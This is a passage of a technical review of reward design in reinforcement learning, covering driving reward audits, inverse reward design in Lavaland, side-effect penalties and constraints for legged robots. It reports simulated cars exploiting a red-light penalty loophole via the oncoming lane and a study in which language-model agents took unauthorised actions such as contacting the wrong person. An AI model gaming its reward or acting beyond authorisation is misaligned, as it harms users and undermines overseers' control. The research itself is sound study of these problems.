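One of the functions that failed had rewards that worked only when the water and food were close together. The participant gave 0.5 points for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. On the smaller grid, neighbouring corners can be 3 steps apart, and an agent that walks from the water to the food arrives without becoming thirsty 73% of the time. Opposite corners can be 9 steps apart, which lowers the figure to 39%. At that distance, the best policy is to stay by the water and collect 0.5 points a step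 while hungry.

Changing the learning algorithm also caused failures. One reward function scored 232,055 over 5,000 training runs with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues chose this comparison because the difference was extreme. When they repeated the test 30 times, the averages were roughly 139,000 and 15,000. They also ranked 107 of the participants' reward functions under four algorithms. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Random variation between training runs may explain some of the disagreement.

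Twenty-two participants tried several reward functions and ended with one that worked in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had passed over an earlier version that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The participants' comments suggest why their functions went wrong. Most (83%) ranked the states from best to worst and gave each a matching number, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. The roundabout function seems to reflect similar reasoning. Its 10-point crash penalty is larger than its 5-point reward for good speed, but the car collects the speed reward ten times a second, so the reward soon outweighs the penalty.

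The experiment does not show how often reward functions for driving systems fail, because it used one toy world with no hazards and designers of these systems have more than an hour to work.

### Region, weather and road type

Abouelazm and colleagues argue that the right reward for a self-driving car depends on the region, because traffic laws differ, and on the weather and the type of road. Many reward functions penalise any departure from a fixed target speed, often the speed limit, regardless of weather or traffic, so a car loses reward for slowing down in fog. Designers also tend to write a reward function for one use, such as city streets, merging or lane changes. None of the reward functions in their review adjusted to the driving context.

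The review bases this on the form of the reward functions and did not test a trained car in a new region. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) ran a test of that kind in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, in Estonia, which records stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line. Yield signs are much more common there, so they treated every line as a yield sign and did not penalise crossing one. They then tested the cars in CARLA, a driving simulator with its own towns and traffic rules, where the cars often violated stop signs.

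Sisask and colleagues watched 117 of these violations. In 62%, there was no other vehicle to give way to, so the car's behavior would have been acceptable at a yield sign. In 24%, the car gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in 14% it drove on and created a danger. A choice that suited Tartu explains the first group fairly well. The dangerous cases probably have another cause, because failing to give way is also wrong at a yield sign.

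### Collision weights in 2025 and 2026

Engineers still set many collision penalties by hand. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle, and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road. If these were the only terms and a parked car scored 0, a car that arrived on just over two trips in seven and hit a vehicle on all the others would score better on average than one that stayed parked. A separate limit on risk could still make the trained car much safer than that.

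*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a constant crash penalty to terms for speed, progress and lane position, the same combination that the audit criticised. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses a collision weight of 0.5 in one reward function and 3 in another. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) also sets its penalty by hand. It scores driving in 3.2-second segments, and a collision replaces the segment's whole score with −5, so progress during that segment cannot offset the crash penalty.

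Sisask and colleagues randomised the weights, following a 2025 system called Gigaflow. Each simulated car had its own collision weight $C$ between 0 and 1, which its policy received as an input, and lost $C(1 + 0.1v)$ points for hitting another vehicle at $v$ metres per second. Pairs in which both cars had a weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. One policy can thus drive cautiously or recklessly depending on its weight, which an engineer can set after training, although a person still has to choose the range of weights.

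Even the top of this range is lenient by the audit's standard. At 50 km/h the largest penalty is 2.4 points. A car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint on its route, about one every 5 seconds, so it earns back the penalty in 48 seconds. Ignoring some smaller terms, a car that collides every 700 metres still scores better than one that stays parked. Yet Gigaflow, which used a similar reward function, averaged more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road when it drove among copies of itself.

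There is a good argument against reading too much into the risk check. Every collision still loses points, so the best policy is both fast and safe wherever the car can be both. The size of the penalty matters when the car has to choose between speed and safety, for example on an icy road where the safe decision is not to set out.

Inverse reinforcement learning instead learns the weights from recorded human driving. Abouelazm and colleagues cite several examples but note that it needs a lot of computing power and varied data. Knox and colleagues add that nobody can check a learned reward directly without already knowing the right one, and they recommend running their own checks on learned rewards too. None of the reward functions from 2025 and 2026 described here takes its collision weight from data.

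### Whether tests and safety layers catch the errors

Designers can reply that they put a policy on the road, not a reward function, and that they can first test the policy in simulation and add a separate safety layer that overrides dangerous actions. Knox and colleagues partly agree about testing. They found no disastrous loopholes in the driving literature and suggest that trial and error had probably removed them.

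Testing exposed a loophole in the penalty used to train the cars from Tartu. The cars lost points for crossing a stop line while the light was red, but each line covered only the lane entering the intersection. Some cars learned to pass the light through the oncoming lane without penalty. CARLA counts red-light violations by a different rule, and Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of them by hand. About 16% involved this detour. In most of the others, the light turned red after the car had crossed the line, which CARLA counted as a violation but the training penalty did not.

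The test caught the error because CARLA's rule did not share the flaw in the training reward. A count of crossed red lines on the Tartu map would have missed every detour. Passing a test may also be weak evidence about later versions of a policy. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found cases in which an agent's behaviour changed abruptly once it became capable enough, sharply reducing its performance on the real goal. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train the final policy for longer than the ones they used to tune the reward, which would give such a change more time to occur. Abouelazm and colleagues found no automatic method for validating driving rewards, only the audit's manual checks, and suggest generating critical traffic scenarios as a first step.

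There is less evidence on safety layers. One design, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, sits on top of a car's planner, calculates the worst-case time to a collision and keeps the car out of critical situations. Abouelazm and colleagues knew of no leading reinforcement learning system for driving that included it. Such a layer could prevent a crash even when the reward favours one, but it would probably allow a car to use an empty oncoming lane to get past a red light, because there would be nothing nearby to hit.

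## A hazard the designer did not foresee

The designers in the driving audit all knew that cars crash, and most of their mistakes were in the size or form of a penalty. A designer can also leave out a hazard. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies this case using the example of an engineer called Alice, who builds a robot to drive to a target across lawns and dirt paths. Her reward function gives higher scores to short routes and to dirt over grass, and it works on the maps she has in mind. When the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered, it drives straight through it.

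*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the same order of events in general terms. A designer hands over an approximate reward function before the agent learns about its environment and chooses a policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' remedy is for the robot to treat the written reward function as evidence of what Alice wants, rather than as a definition, and to consider which maps she wrote it for.

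### Why a map without lava cannot fix the weight on lava

In the simplest version of the problem, the reward for a path $\xi$ is a weighted count of the squares it crosses:

$$r(\xi; w) = w^\top \phi(\xi) = w_{target}\,n_{target} + w_{dirt}\,n_{dirt} + w_{grass}\,n_{grass} + w_{lava}\,n_{lava}.$$

Suppose the target is worth 1 point, each square of dirt 0.1 and each square of grass −0.2. On Alice's map, a path to the target over eight squares of dirt and two of grass scores 0.8 − 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. The map has no lava, so $n_{lava}$ is zero and the path scores 1.4 whether the weight on lava is −100, 0 or 100. The lava weight doesn't affect the score of any other path on the map either, so the best path stays the same and Alice cannot detect a wrong weight by watching the robot there.

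Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this into a calculation. They assumed that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour on the training map, judged by what she really wants. If $w^*$ are the true weights, $\tilde w$ the written ones and $\tilde M$ the training map, then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big),$$

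where $\tilde\phi$ is the average terrain count of the paths that a robot following $\tilde w$ takes on $\tilde M$. A large $\beta$ describes a designer who rarely makes mistakes. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the true weights after it has seen the written ones:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi(v)\big)\,dv.$$

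$P(w)$ is the prior, the robot's initial belief about $w$. The integral runs over every reward function $v$ that Alice could have written, and $\tilde\phi(v)$ is the terrain count that $v$ would have produced.

Without lava on the training map, the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero for every $v$, so the lava weight drops out of both the numerator and $\tilde Z$. If the prior treats the weights as independent, reading the reward function does not change the robot's belief about the lava weight.

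Alice might think of lava and write a penalty of 100 for it, but name only lava-free maps as her training maps. The penalty would then make no difference to the calculation, because it had no effect on behaviour on those maps. She would have to include a map with lava for the penalty to count.

The integral takes too much computation to evaluate exactly, because each possible reward function requires solving the map again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of reward functions. The other is based on inverse reinforcement learning. The robot computes how it would drive on the training map under Alice's reward function, treats that driving as $\beta$ demonstrations from a person, and infers the weights from them. These imaginary demonstrations contain no lava either, so the lava weight stays as uncertain as before.

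### Planning for the worst case

A robot that is uncertain about lava may still cross it. If the robot maximises expected reward, it treats each weight as equal to its average. Suppose each step loses the robot 0.1 points, the path across the lava takes 5 steps, one of them on lava, and the path around it takes 15. If the robot's possible lava weights range from −2 to 2 with an average of 0, crossing scores −0.5 on average and the detour scores −1.5, so the robot crosses.

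Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a set of weights from the robot's belief and chose the path that does best under the worst of them. In the example, the worst case for crossing is −2.5, so the robot takes the detour. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, using beliefs inferred from demonstrations. In a small grid with one tile of unknown reward, a planner using the average reward valued the route over the tile at 8.0 and the route around it at 5.2. When the planner subtracted two standard deviations, the value of the route over the tile fell to 2.7 and the agent went around.

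Worst-case planning still depends on penalty size. If the detour takes 50 steps, it scores −5, and the robot crosses the lava even when it plans for the worst case. To prevent this, the set of possible lava weights would have to include one below −4.5. The prior's range therefore has to be wide enough, just as a hand-picked penalty has to be large enough, but one range covers every unfamiliar terrain without anyone having to name them.

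Another hand-picked setting is whether the planner takes the worst weights separately at every step or once for the whole path. Taking them at every step proved much more robust. For a whole path, a single sampled set of weights has to contain the worst value for every terrain at once, and a small sample may not include one.

The robot also needs a reference point for scoring its options. If an engineer shifts the feature values so that one option has only zeros, that option scores zero under all weights. A cautious robot then picks it unless every sampled set of weights favours the alternative. The average terrain count on the training map worked best as a reference point, and it makes the robot fall back on routes like those it would have taken there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this worked because the training and test maps were similar, and they expected the best reference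 point to depend on the situation.

### The Lavaland experiment

They tested the method on simulated grids that they called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, which keeps the ratio of dirt to grass the same. One robot followed the written reward function literally, while others used inverse reward design with one of the two approximations. The measure was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. The experiment had four conditions:

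| Condition | What the robot senses | Result with inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Lava indicator | a separate signal for each terrain, including lava | avoided lava reliably |
| Two sensors | two sets of signals that agree in training but disagree on lava | went to the misleading squares less often |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per square, with no signal for lava | about as good as with indicators |
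| Classifier features | the output of a classifier that sorts squares into dirt, grass or target | clearly worse |

In the two-sensor condition, lava gives the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. A reward function based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, so the cautious robot heads for a target that registers as a target on both.

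The conditions without a lava indicator are more realistic, because an engineer who forgets about lava will not build a lava detector. For the raw observations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target and fitted a linear formula that predicts the reward from the 50 numbers. Lava produces a combination of numbers that was not in those examples, so the formula's prediction for lava is arbitrary. Many other formulas would have led to the same driving in training, and some of them give lava a very low reward. The cautious robot therefore avoided lava, even though it had no concept of lava.

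The classifier made the task harder for every robot. It has to label each lava square as dirt, grass or target, and across a whole map there is a fair chance that it labels at least one as a target, which gives the literal robot a reason to drive there. The classifier makes inverse reward design harder by changing the observations nonlinearly before any reward applies. The method has to find a linear reward that explains driving based on the classifier's output and also estimate how uncertain that reward is. Finding a linear reward that fits is much easier with raw observations, because the written reward is already linear.

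This supports part of the claim that hand-written safety does not transfer. A new kind of hazard appeared while the reward function stayed the same, and the robot that took that function literally drove into the hazard. But the remedy kept Alice's reward function and added only information about where she had tested it, with no record of past failures. The measure is also lenient, because a robot that stood still would never touch lava.

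The robot is cautious about everything unfamiliar. A pot of gold that was absent from training has the same uncertain weight as lava, so the robot avoids it too. The method also assumes that some linear reward comes close to the true one. If the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no linear formula would describe what Alice wants. Its model of the designer assumes independent mistakes, but people may repeat the same mistake. And since the inference has to solve a planning problem many times, it was too slow for complex environments. Computing time may be less of a problem now. The experiments in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core, except those on Atari games, which took up to about 7 hours on a graphics card.

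### One reward function per environment

No person designed a reward function in the Lavaland experiment. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked people to design them and used the same mathematics to make the work easier. A designer usually looks for one set of weights that works in every training environment, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate reward function $\tilde\theta_i$ for each environment $\tilde M_i$ and then combined them:

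$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, \tilde M_i).$$

Lava was a problem because a weight has no effect on the robot's behaviour when the thing it applies to is absent, but here that fact is useful. Suppose one room contains a vase but no person, and another contains a person but no vase. The weight that a designer gives to the vase in the second room has no effect on the robot's behaviour there, so the formula uses only the vase's weight from the first room. When choosing weights for a room, the designer can therefore concentrate on what is in it.

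Ratner and colleagues recruited 30 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to set reward weights for a grid world and 60 to set them for a simulated Jaco robot arm. The arm had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Participants used sliders to set four weights, one each for the arm's distance from the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. Each participant designed one reward function for all environments and a separate one for each environment. The grid world study used five training environments and 100 new ones for testing.

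Across the two studies, designing separate reward functions took 51.4% less time on average and reduced regret in new environments by 69.8%. Regret is the true reward the robot loses by not taking the best possible path. In the grid world, the average rating for ease of use rose from 2.35 to 5.49. Some of the gain could have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from designing the reward functions separately, so Ratner and colleagues also applied the inference to the single reward functions. This lowered regret in the grid world, but the separate reward functions still did better.

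Three follow-up experiments, with 80 people each, varied the environments. The advantage of designing a reward separately for each environment shrank to 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. Designing separately helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. It helped less with all five, because the designer still had to balance everything at once, and with only two, because the balance was easy to find either way. The saving in time was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

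People took longer to design rewards for environments in which few reward functions produce the right path, but those rewards led to lower regret afterwards. Such environments rule out more wrong weights, whereas a map without lava can't rule out any weight for lava.

These results count against the broad claim that manual reward design cannot generalise. People wrote every reward function by hand, and the combined result worked better in new layouts than one hand-written in the usual way. However, the new layouts contained familiar features, and the results measure regret rather than collisions. Participants also saw the path they were meant to produce, so they had no chance to forget a hazard. The robot planned with the average of its beliefs, without the caution used in Lavaland. Only the prior would again determine the weight of anything missing from all the training environments.

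### Asking about hazards

A robot that is unsure of a weight could ask its designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) has the program choose questions that each ask the designer to pick the best of a few reward functions. In the paper's example, an assistant books flights for Alice. She would pay \$3 more to avoid an overnight flight, but she forgets to say so because the assistant already picks the \$7 daytime flight she wants. The program can then ask her to choose between a reward function that selects a \$6 overnight flight and one that selects an \$8 daytime flight. Her answer shows that she minds flying overnight.

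In tests with simulated designers, as few as five answers to small questions led to better results in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. The method works when the training environment contains a hazard that the best policy happens to avoid, but Mindermann and colleagues state that it cannot infer the weight of a feature absent from training, such as lava.

More recent methods that start from a hand-written reward can also miss hazards the designer did not foresee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trains a policy on the written reward and asks people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. It then corrects the reward only where it was too high. On standard tests of reward hacking, this worked much better than learning a reward from scratch, so the hand-written reward was worth keeping. But people can object to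 a hazard such as lava only if it appears in some of the behaviour they compare.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible reward functions, those that correlate well enough with the true one. This extends planning for several possible rewards to the training of policies. But if engineers measure that correlation on data without lava, a reward function that favours lava will qualify for the set as easily as one that penalises it.

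One way around the obstacle is to ask about events that have never happened. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) start with two language models, one playing the person who wants the task done and the other a facilitator. From a description of the task and of what the system can observe, the models draw up a short list of measurable features. The program then invents outcomes by drawing a value for each feature from a plausible range, and asks which of two outcomes is better. Each pair differs in at most two features, which makes the comparison easier. The answers determine how much weight each feature gets.

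Alice could say in this way that she prefers a 30-step trip without lava to a 20-step trip that crosses one square of it, without any robot having to go near lava. The lava weight no longer depends on the training map, but lava still has to be on the list of features. The language models may or may not include it, though they could draw on common knowledge about hazards, such as a hot pan in a kitchen.

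Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulated pandemic rules, insulin doses and highway driving. They measured how closely each learned reward's ranking of 500 recorded runs matched the true reward's ranking. The learned rewards matched it better than reward functions that a language model wrote directly, and giving the language model an extremely detailed description of the true reward often helped no more than giving it none. Formulas or a language model, not people, supplied the preferences, and the runs came from training in the same environments, so the tests did not include an unforeseen hazard.

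### Penalising the loss of future options

A different approach is to penalise damage in general, without asking what the damaged object is. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reasoned that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it. They gave the agent an extra reward for the tasks it could still do:

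$$r_{aux}(s) = \beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big].$$

Each future task $i$ is to reach a particular state of the world, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get there from $s$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a goal 10 steps away is worth 0.90 and an unreachable one is worth nothing. $F(i)$ weights all possible states equally. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that, and here $\beta$ sets the importance of future tasks. In a room where the vase can be whole or broken, it is whole in about half of all states. Breaking it makes all of those states unreachable, so the agent loses roughly half of its extra reward.

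This reward can also give the agent an incentive to interfere with people. If a person is about to eat a piece of sushi, every future task involving that sushi will soon be impossible, so the agent earns more reward by taking it away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagined a reference agent that had done nothing since the start, and replaced $N_i(s)$ with the larger of the two agents' distances to the goal. The agent then gets no credit for preserving a task that would have become impossible if it had done nothing. They proved that in a world without chance, this change removes the incentive to interfere.

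They compared the methods on small grids. In one, a person eats the sushi when it reaches the end of a conveyor belt. In the others, the agent can break a vase or push boxes into places where it cannot retrieve them. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per run after training. "Reversibility" is an older method that rewards the agent for being able to return to its starting state.

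| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes, two coins | Three boxes, three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

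The reversibility method failed in the tasks with boxes because those tasks require an irreversible step, such as collecting a coin. Once the agent cannot return to its starting state, trapping a box does not reduce its reward any further. The future-task reward still distinguishes a box the agent can move from one stuck in a corner. However, the exact method of computing this reward ran out of memory on the largest grid, and the neural network used there instead left about one side effect per run.

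The same rule worked on every grid because its formula contains no vases or boxes. Krakovna and colleagues still had to search for the highest $\beta$ at which each agent could do its task, and each agent had to learn the values for its own grid over at least 50,000 runs. The method removes the incentive to cause damage, but an agent could still break things by accident during training.

The reference agent is also hard to define. "Doing nothing" has a simple meaning on a grid, but a less simple one for a car on a motorway. Suppose an agent opens a door, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the door is closed. Comparing the agent with one that has done nothing since the start gives it a reason to close the door. But the same comparison can also reward an agent for undoing its work. An agent that earns its reward by lifting a vase off a conveyor belt may put the vase back afterwards,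 because the reference agent would have left it there. Krakovna and colleagues could describe the right comparison for environments where chance affects outcomes, but not how to make it outside a simulator.

The future-task reward would not have kept the robot off the lava in Lavaland, because Alice wants the robot to avoid that terrain but driving over it puts no later goal out of reach. The reward would discourage driving over lava that destroys the robot, but only once the agent had learned that the lava does so. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the related criticism that the method protects the agent's own options, which may differ from those of the people around it.

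*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) finds a similar preference for keeping options open in ordinary penalty-based training. When training also rewards randomness in the choice of actions, the best policies stay further from the forbidden states because more safe actions are available at a distance. Keeping this distance made the policies more robust to random errors in their actions, but an engineer still has to mark the forbidden states.

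*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by testing finished systems. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent did something that nobody had authorised, such as contacting the wrong person. The rate was 12.8% among runs that achieved the user's goal and 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous instructions. A penalty for lost options would probably do little to prevent many of these errors, because an email is just as irreversible when it goes to the right person.

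## One set of written constraints on seven legged robots

Hand-written limits can carry over to very different robots, despite the claim of Srinivasan and colleagues. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking policies for six four-legged robots and the two-legged Atlas with the same three reward terms and the same eleven constraints. The robots weighed between 11 and 135 kg, and the tallest was 1.9 metres tall. For each new robot, Kim and colleagues retuned one reward coefficient and adjusted some of the limits, mostly to suit its size.

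Each policy has to follow a commanded speed and turning rate over rough ground without a camera, using measurements such as joint angles and body tilt. Kim and colleagues trained the policies in a simulator with random hills, steps and stairs. The first policy for each robot also received information that only a simulator can supply, such as ground friction. A second policy then learned to imitate the first using the robot's own sensors, so that it could run on a real machine.

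### Rewards for the task, constraints for the rest

The reward has three terms:

$$r = -k_c\,E_{command} - k_\tau\,\|\tau\|^2 - k_s\,E_{jerk}.$$

$E_{command}$ is the squared error in following the command, $\tau$ is the list of joint torques, and $E_{jerk}$ measures how abruptly the policy changes its joint targets. Earlier walking policies had 6 to 14 reward terms, including penalties for slipping or hitting the ground with the body. Kim and colleagues turned such penalties into two kinds of constraints.

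A probabilistic constraint limits how often something undesirable happens. The cost is 1 on every step where it happens and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the probability of the event, which must stay below a limit $D_k$. Kim and colleagues point out that a limit of zero is hard to meet when outcomes are partly random. For contact by any part of the robot except its feet, $D_k$ is 0.025, or one step in 40. The policy acts 100 times a second, so this limit alone would permit an average of 2.5 steps of contact per second. The joint constraints are looser for any single joint, because each of the 12 joints contributes only a twelfth of the cost. One joint could spend 30% of its time out of range if the others always stayed within range.

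An average constraint uses a physical quantity as the cost and requires its average to stay below a limit. For example, the average speed at which the feet slide along the ground might have to stay below 0.2 metres per second.

For training, both kinds of constraint become limits on a discounted total cost, as in a constrained Markov decision process. A cost that averages $D_k$ per step has a discounted total of $d_k = D_k/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of 0.025 per step becomes a limit of 2.5 on the total.

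### How a barrier enforces a limit

The multiplier method raises the price of a cost after the policy has exceeded its limit. Kim and colleagues instead used a logarithmic barrier, which raises the price as the policy approaches the limit:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k}\log\big(d_k - J_{C_k}(\pi)\big).$$

$J$ is the expected total reward, $J_{C_k}$ is the expected total of cost $k$, and the expression inside the logarithm is the margin that the policy has left. Differentiating the barrier gives the price of one more unit of cost:

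$$\frac{1}{t\,\big(d_k - J_{C_k}(\pi)\big)}.$$

With $t = 100$, the slope of the barrier penalty is 0.01 when the margin is 1 and 0.2 when the margin is 0.05. A constraint that a robot meets easily therefore has almost no effect, so Kim and colleagues could keep all eleven constraints on for every robot.

The difficulty is that the logarithm has no value once the cost exceeds the limit, and an untrained policy exceeds several limits at once. *Feedback MPC for Torque-Controlled Legged Robots* (2019) describes one remedy, a relaxed barrier that switches from the logarithm to a quadratic curve near the limit. *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards* (2024) places a relaxed barrier of this type inside the reward, to guide a robot's style of movement without strictly enforcing it. Kim and colleagues kept the logarithm and moved the limit. At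 update $i$, the limit is

$$d_k^i = \max\big(d_k,\ J_{C_k}(\pi_i) + \alpha\,d_k\big).$$

Suppose the true limit is 2.5 and $\alpha = 0.02$. A policy with a cost of 40 gets a temporary limit of 40.05. If the next update brings the cost down to 30, the limit drops to 30.05. The policy always starts an update 0.05 below its temporary limit, so the price stays at 0.2 until the cost falls below 2.45 and the true limit takes over. (In practice the algorithm also rescales the costs, which changes these prices.)

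Under the formula, raising $t$ or $\alpha$ lowers the penalty for a violation, which explains what happened when Kim and colleagues varied the settings. When they multiplied either one by ten, Raibo, the quadruped on which they had developed the system, had 0.44 to 0.45 units of unwanted body motion, above the limit of 0.35. Dividing $t$ by ten kept Raibo well inside every limit but made it worse at following commands. The original values, $t = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.02$, worked for all seven robots.

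### What changed from robot to robot

The table lists each constraint, what Kim and colleagues changed for a new robot, and the result closest to the limit among the seven simulated robots after training.

| Constraint | Limit | Change for a new robot | Closest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles out of range | 0.025 | equivalent ranges for all quadrupeds; hip ranges set by hand for Atlas | 0.019 |
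| Joint speeds out of range | 0.025 | ranges read from the robot's description file | 0.021 |
| Joint torques out of range | 0.025 | ranges read from the robot's description file | 0.004 |
| Contact other than with the feet | 0.025 | none | 0.008 |
| Body at a bad height or tilt | 0.025 | height range scaled to size | 0.009 |
| Feet out of rhythm | 0.25 | pattern for two legs on Atlas | 0.17 |
| Unwanted body motion | 0.35 | none | 0.33 |
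| Sliding feet (m/s) | 0.2 | 0.5 on Atlas | 0.15; Atlas 0.35 |
| Foot lift, at least | 7 cm | 5 cm on the two smallest, 15 cm on Atlas | 8 cm; 8 cm; 17 cm |
| Foot height, at most | 11 cm | 9 cm on the two smallest, 20 cm on Atlas | 9 cm; 6 cm; 12 cm |
| Left-right asymmetry | 0.1 | none | 0.08 |

Every robot met every constraint, for 77 successes out of 77. The speed and torque ranges came from the description file, a standard file that can list a robot's joints and motor ratings, so nobody had to choose them. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026) likewise uses the official specifications of two humanoids to limit how fast each joint command may change.

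Atlas needed the most manual work. Kim and colleagues watched online videos of it walking and chose hip ranges that would stop it from spreading its legs. They also relaxed the limit on sliding because the simulator modelled its feet as boxes, whereas the quadrupeds' feet were spheres.

The coefficients for following commands and for smoothness stayed at 10 and 0.06 throughout. Only the torque coefficient needed retuning:

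| Robot | Torque coefficient before the correction for mass |
|---|---|
| Mini-cheetah | 0.03 |
| Go1 | 0.025 |
| Raibo, Anymal B | 0.005 |
| Anymal C | 0.003 |
| Hound | 0.0025 |
| Atlas | 0.001 |

A formula then divided each coefficient by the robot's mass, so the coefficient used in training differed by a factor of more than 300 between the smallest quadrupeds and Atlas.

A rough calculation suggests why adjusting for mass alone was not enough. The torque needed to hold up a robot grows with its weight and the length of its legs. Going from 11 kg with 0.4-metre legs to 135 kg with 0.9-metre legs multiplies the torque by about 28 and its square by about 760. Dividing the squared torque by mass, which grows by a factor of 12, still leaves a factor of about 60, while the hand-tuned coefficients differ by a factor of 25 to 30. Kim and colleagues also attribute the need for retuning to other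 properties, such as the motors and the inertia of the legs.

### Why a limit may travel better than a weight

As with the lava penalty, the effect of a weight depends on the other terms in the reward. A larger robot produces larger torques, so the same weight subtracts more reward and leaves less incentive to follow commands. A torque limit doesn't depend on those other terms, because it concerns only one motor.

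The barrier also adjusts the penalty to the strength needed to enforce a limit. Kim and colleagues doubled the torque coefficient in one test and the smoothness coefficient in another. Both times, Raibo's behaviour changed as intended and the robot still met all its constraints.

They also worked through a small example in which a robot learns to trot. At first it made unwanted contact with the ground at a rate of 0.32. A penalty weight of 1 reduced this to 0.21, a weight of 100 to 0.02 and a weight of 10,000 to zero. They then raised the weight for sliding feet from 1 to 100 to 10,000, but 10,000 slowed the robot, so they lowered it to 1,000. Fixing contact, sliding and rhythm took nine rounds of training with penalties and three with constraints, because the first guess at each limit worked. The designers of the method chose the example and did the tuning, so the number of rounds is weak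 evidence that constraints are easier to tune, but the example does show how hard it is to predict a penalty's effect from its weight.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, found the same with energy use on BRUCE, a humanoid 70 cm tall. They tried penalty weights across three orders of magnitude, but small ones saved little energy and large ones made the robot fall. They then replaced the penalty with a limit and tried five values between 20 and 100 joules for 24 seconds of walking, of which 60 worked best. On the real robot, the motors drew an average of 1.7 watts with the policy trained under the limit, compared with 3.9 watts with one trained with the penalty.

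A limit set in physical units can still depend on the task. Huang and colleagues raised the limit to 70 and 80 joules for faster walking, and expect climbing stairs to require a looser one. *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps torque at 10 newton metres for walking, 12 for controlling the robot's orientation in flight, and the motor's maximum for jumping. Constraints can also depend on terrain. In *SoloParkour* (2024), those on body orientation and the number of feet on the ground apply only on flat ground and the easier training terrain.

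Most of the limits that Kim and colleagues left unchanged are shares of time, such as 2.5% of steps, measured against a range that suits the particular robot. The limits set as lengths had to change, but lengths are easier to adjust than coefficients. An engineer can tell from Mini-cheetah's size that a foot lift of 7 cm is too high and try 5 cm, but nothing about the robot suggests that a torque coefficient of 0.005 should become 0.03.

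### Two real robots and a twelve-term reward

Kim and colleagues ran the policies on their laboratory's two real robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah. Both walked over stairs, loose planks, soft ground and piles of leaves that hid obstacles. Raibo also climbed slippery slopes of about 32° at 1 metre per second, roughly double the speed in earlier work. In 25 minutes of sensor data from Raibo's outdoor walks, its joints exceeded their limits on angle, speed and torque at rates of 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, all well below the permitted rate of 0.025. Kim and colleagues checked only these three constraints on the real robot because its sensors measure them directly. Unwanted contact with the ground, which matters more for safety, was measured only in simulation.

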